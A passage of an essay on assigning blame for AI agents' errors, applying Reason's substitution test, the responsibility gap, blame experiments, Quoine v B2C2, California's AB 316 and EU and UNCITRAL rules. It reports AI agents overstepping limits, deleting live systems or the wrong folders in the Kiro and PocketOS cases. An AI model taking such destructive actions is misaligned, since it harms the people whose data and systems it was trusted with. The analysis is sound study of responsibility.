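The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. If a comparable person would probably have done the same, blame is inappropriate. Reason also suggests asking colleagues of the person involved whether they could be sure they wouldn't have made a similar error.

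The technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster fails the substitution test, because a properly trained technician would have done the work differently. But he was largely self-taught and inadequately supervised, so Reason puts most of the responsibility on the system. Past errors don't make the latest one more blameworthy, though they may mean that the person needs training or a different job.

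The type of error affects the third question. Reason regards slips and lapses as generally the least blameworthy errors. But a slip is more culpable if the person was knowingly breaking a safety rule, because they should have realised that this made errors more likely and more dangerous. He thinks that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

Amazon's engineer probably passes this test. If other engineers had similar permissions, replacing this one would have changed nothing. Medsker and Virmani also report that Amazon's rule requiring two people to approve a change had never covered an agent's decisions. They compare the engineer to a car's crumple zone, using the researcher M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails.

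### The substitution test for identical copies

The substitution test gives strange results when applied to the agent itself, because the nearest thing to a colleague with the same training is another copy of the same model.

In three runs out of 200, the agent writes clients-b where a substitute copy would very probably have written clients-a. The agent therefore fails the test, although the copy has the same weights and the same 1.5% chance of error. When the agent relies on the out-of-date note about the auditors and deletes the wrong folder on every run, it passes, because any copy would have done the same. When the substitute is a copy, the test measures how repeatable an error is, which does not show whether the agent was at fault.

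Reason's question for colleagues fails in the opposite way when the colleagues are copies of the model. Any copy could make an error that the model makes on three runs in 200, or even on one in a million, so by that standard nearly every error a model makes is blameless.

Comparing the agent with a human administrator or with other models gives more useful answers. If a competent administrator would have looked up which systems used a storage volume before deleting it, the agent fell short of the standard for the job. If other companies' models would have checked, the problem may lie in how this model's developer trained it. If none would have, the whole industry may have the same weakness, but that doesn't make the agent safe to use.

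An error by one copy of a model is evidence about all its copies, whereas an airline can infer little about its other pilots from one pilot's absent-mindedness. A company that uses the agent for 1,000 jobs should expect about 15 wrong deletions, and the chance of having none is less than one in a million. The company therefore can't reasonably claim to be surprised that some occur, even if each one is unexpected.

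The test is therefore best applied to people. Would another competent developer have released a model with that error rate, and would another careful customer have let it delete folders without a backup? In Reason's summary of the law, people are reckless if they deliberately take an unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they cause harm that a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen and avoided. A developer who measured the error rate and hid it from customers might be reckless, and one who never measured it might be negligent even if every deletion was a slip by the agent.

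### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument has three main steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
2. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators can't fully predict or control what it will do.
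3. Therefore nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

One reply is that the first step is too demanding if it requires knowledge of each particular act. Clarke describes Bob, who lets his eight-year-old son walk the family dog alone. The dog has been aggressive towards other dogs, but Bob doesn't think of this, and the dog bites a neighbour. Bob couldn't have predicted that bite or controlled the dog from home, but the bite was his fault because he knew enough to see that the walk was risky. A developer who knows that an agent sometimes deletes the wrong folder is in a similar position.

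A second reply is that people control the machine in other ways. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argued that we should often see a machine's actions as part of a collaboration in which people set the goals, supervise the machine and can stop or change it. Medsker and Virmani likewise trace an agent's decision to delete a live system to the people who set its permissions, trained it and deployed it.

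But tracing a decision back to people doesn't show that any of them was at fault. In the PocketOS case, Crane, Railway and the companies that supplied the model and the programming tool all contributed, and each can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about government officials, so the problem isn't unique to machines.

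In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard went further and denied that the gap exists, arguing that our ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to deal with such cases. John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) casts doubt on this by arguing that people who suffer harm often want to find someone who deserves punishment. When a robot does the harm, there may be no suitable candidate, even if somebody pays compensation.

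The size of the responsibility gap depends on the type of error. It is small when an agent loses an instruction because the software condensed its session, since developers know this happens. It is larger when training produces a wrong aim that no reasonable developer could have discovered. There may then be nobody to blame, as with many natural disasters, but a court or legislature can still decide who pays.

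Sometimes a person is to blame but the victim can't find them. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out that the victim sees what an agent does but not whose account it runs on, while the company hosting the model has the account records but doesn't know which account to look for. They propose planting distinctive text, such as an unusual reference number, where the agent will read it, so that the hosting company can search its logs for that text. They call harm unintentional if the operator didn't seek it, but stress that this doesn't settle whether the operator is responsible.

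### How people judge the same harm by a human and a machine

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and his colleagues studied how people assign blame. They wrote dozens of short scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether a person or a machine took the action. Online participants in the United States read one version, chosen at random, and rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was, among other things.

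In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town. A politician or an algorithm must choose between saving half the population for certain and trying to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the attempt to save everyone failed, participants judged the algorithm much more harshly than the politician, although both had made the same choice with the same information.

Across the scenarios, people tended to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They were often harsher on machines for physical harm, such as a car crash, and harsher on humans for unfair treatment, such as discrimination in hiring. Calling the harm an accident therefore seems to help a person more than a machine, since an observer who sees no good intention behind the machine's action can judge only the damage.

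People don't always blame the machine more, however. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues told participants about crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car. When both made errors, participants blamed the person more. Similarly, in the Kiro case, Amazon blamed an engineer's permissions rather than the agent's plan.

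Both sets of experiments used written stories, at a time when most people had little experience of AI agents. The results describe how people assigned blame, which may not be how they should assign it.

### Quoine and the programmer's state of mind

Courts have already had to decide what a person knew when only software carried out the transaction. The best-known case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), about trades between computer programs on a cryptocurrency exchange.

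Quoine ran the exchange and supplied most of the prices there through its own program. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but, through an oversight, didn't update that program, which lost access to outside market data. With few orders left on the exchange, Quoine's system wrongly calculated that two traders could no longer cover their loans, and it automatically bought the currency Ether to close their positions.

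The best price available came from a trading company called B2C2. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether so that the software would have a price to use if the market was empty. The normal price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for Ether worth around 12 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

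Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because of a unilateral mistake, meaning that one side was mistaken and the other knew, or should have known, and took advantage. Because nobody on either side knew about the trades when they happened, the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the software until the contracts formed. It asked whether he had expected that only someone who was mistaken would accept his price, and had meant to exploit this. The majority found that he had not, and held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades.

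One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed and would have asked whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. I think his approach makes more sense when the price is 250 times the normal one. The majority answered that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, so the court shouldn't give them that chance afterwards.

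Quoine's forgotten update may have been a lapse, but the type of error mattered little to the result, which depended on what the other side knew. The law also uses "mistake" much more broadly than Reason does. The Singapore Court of Appeal quotes a 1939 English case in which sellers had stated their price wrongly and the buyer must have realised it. The error looks like a slip and the judge called it "an accident", but the case is a standard example in the law of mistake.

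The decision remains an important precedent, but the majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. A language model that samples its words isn't deterministic in this sense, and its developers may not know why it offered a particular price. A court could still apply the majority's view that programmers need to foresee only the type of error, not the exact one, since developers can often do that for a language model.

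### California's ban on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (2025), which the bill AB 316 created, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. No earlier statute explicitly dealt with autonomy as a defence, according to the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *AB 316* lists the state's federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

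This section of the California Civil Code doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Someone who sues for negligence must still show that the defendant had a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused the harm. It also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

The law doesn't mention slips, lapses or mistakes, but the type of error can affect those remaining arguments. Suppose a company's agent deletes a customer's folder. The company can't argue that the agent decided to do it on its own, but it could argue that a failing disk in the customer's computer caused the loss, or that nobody could have foreseen another program moving files into the folder at that moment. It would be harder to argue that a lapse was unforeseeable if the company's own engineers had reported the same lapse a month earlier.

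### Defective products in the European Union

The Product Liability Directive that the European Union adopted in 2024 applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

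A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product might keep learning after release. A manufacturer therefore can't defeat a claim just by showing that it took reasonable care, or that the agent was only following its probabilities. It has some defences, including that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may restrict that one.

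The type of error makes little difference under this test. An agent that writes the wrong folder name and one that follows a wrong rule may both be defective. An outside accident is different because it can cause harm even when the product is sound. If a storm cuts the power while the agent is moving files, the loss alone doesn't show that the agent was defective. If the technical evidence is too complex for the claimant, a court can presume a defect or a causal link under certain conditions, so the claimant may not need to show what happened inside the model.

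The directive would leave many of the losses in this area uncovered. Only individuals can claim, and destroyed data counts only if its owner didn't use it for professional purposes. A family that loses its photographs might have a claim, but a business like PocketOS would have to rely on its contracts or other laws. The EU had also planned a directive on AI liability, but Medsker and Virmani note that the European Commission withdrew it.

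### Unexpected actions in automated contracts

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The model law is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. It includes a rule for when automated systems do something their users didn't expect.

Under this rule, the other party to a contract can't rely on the system's action if the party responsible for the system couldn't reasonably have expected that action and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

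Suppose an office's purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs, when every previous order was for about ten. The supplier should probably realise that the office didn't expect this, so the supplier couldn't insist on the sale. If the agent ordered 12 chairs when the office wanted ten, the supplier would have no reason to suspect an error and could rely on the order.

The rule treats an order the same whether it came from an unlucky draw, a forgotten limit or a false belief about the number of staff. The cause matters only if it affects what the office should have expected. An office whose agent has already added three extra zeros twice would struggle to argue that the third time was unexpected. The rule also covers only dealings between parties to a contract, so it doesn't help a stranger whose files an agent deletes.

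### Whether to call AI harms accidents

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI often divide them into accidents, in which a system does something its developers didn't want, and misuse, in which people deliberately use a system to do harm. Krueger (2023) objects to this division in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. "X-risk" means existential risk, which includes human extinction.

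Krueger expects that a disaster would most likely happen because people under competitive pressure deployed a system irresponsibly when they should have known better. He argues that calling this an accident makes it sound unpredictable and clears those people of responsibility. The word "misuse" suggests that someone wanted the result, but he thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He prefers to call most of the risk "structural", like the risk of climate change, because it comes largely from incentives that push companies to be less careful.

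Several people defended the word "accident" in replies to the post. John Wentworth associated it with industrial accidents, in which the risk was painfully obvious and nobody reduced it. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more likely to let companies avoid blame, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point.

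Steven Byrnes imagined someone who drives with his eyes closed for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally hits a shop. "Accidentally" sounds natural here, yet nobody would conclude that the driver was blameless. Byrnes also noted that the official inquiry into the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu pointed out, however, that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody was at fault.

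Rob Bensinger worried that if people spoke of "recklessness risk" instead of "accident risk", researchers who didn't feel reckless would assume it had nothing to do with them. His own objection to "accident" was that it sounds too minor to describe the end of the world. *Proposal*, another forum post, recommends "accident risk" for the danger from AI systems that don't share human aims, partly because it reminds people that such a system is a machine and needn't be malicious.

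Much of this disagreement is about connotations. Krueger later explained that he objects less to the words "accident" and "misuse" than to treating them as if they covered every case. He is right that they don't. Self-driving car engineers once disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors. If such a car hits someone, it isn't misuse, because nobody intended the collision. But the engineers knowingly made it more likely, and calling it just an "accident" leaves that out.

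The case for keeping the word "accident" is that people need a short way to say that nobody wanted the harm, and many newcomers assume that AI is dangerous only in the hands of bad people. "Unintended" also conveys this, and Krueger thought that "unintentional" would usually be the better term. Unlike "accident", these words don't suggest that the harm had nothing to do with anyone's decisions. A writer can still add that the harm was foreseeable, or that a company foresaw it and released the system anyway.
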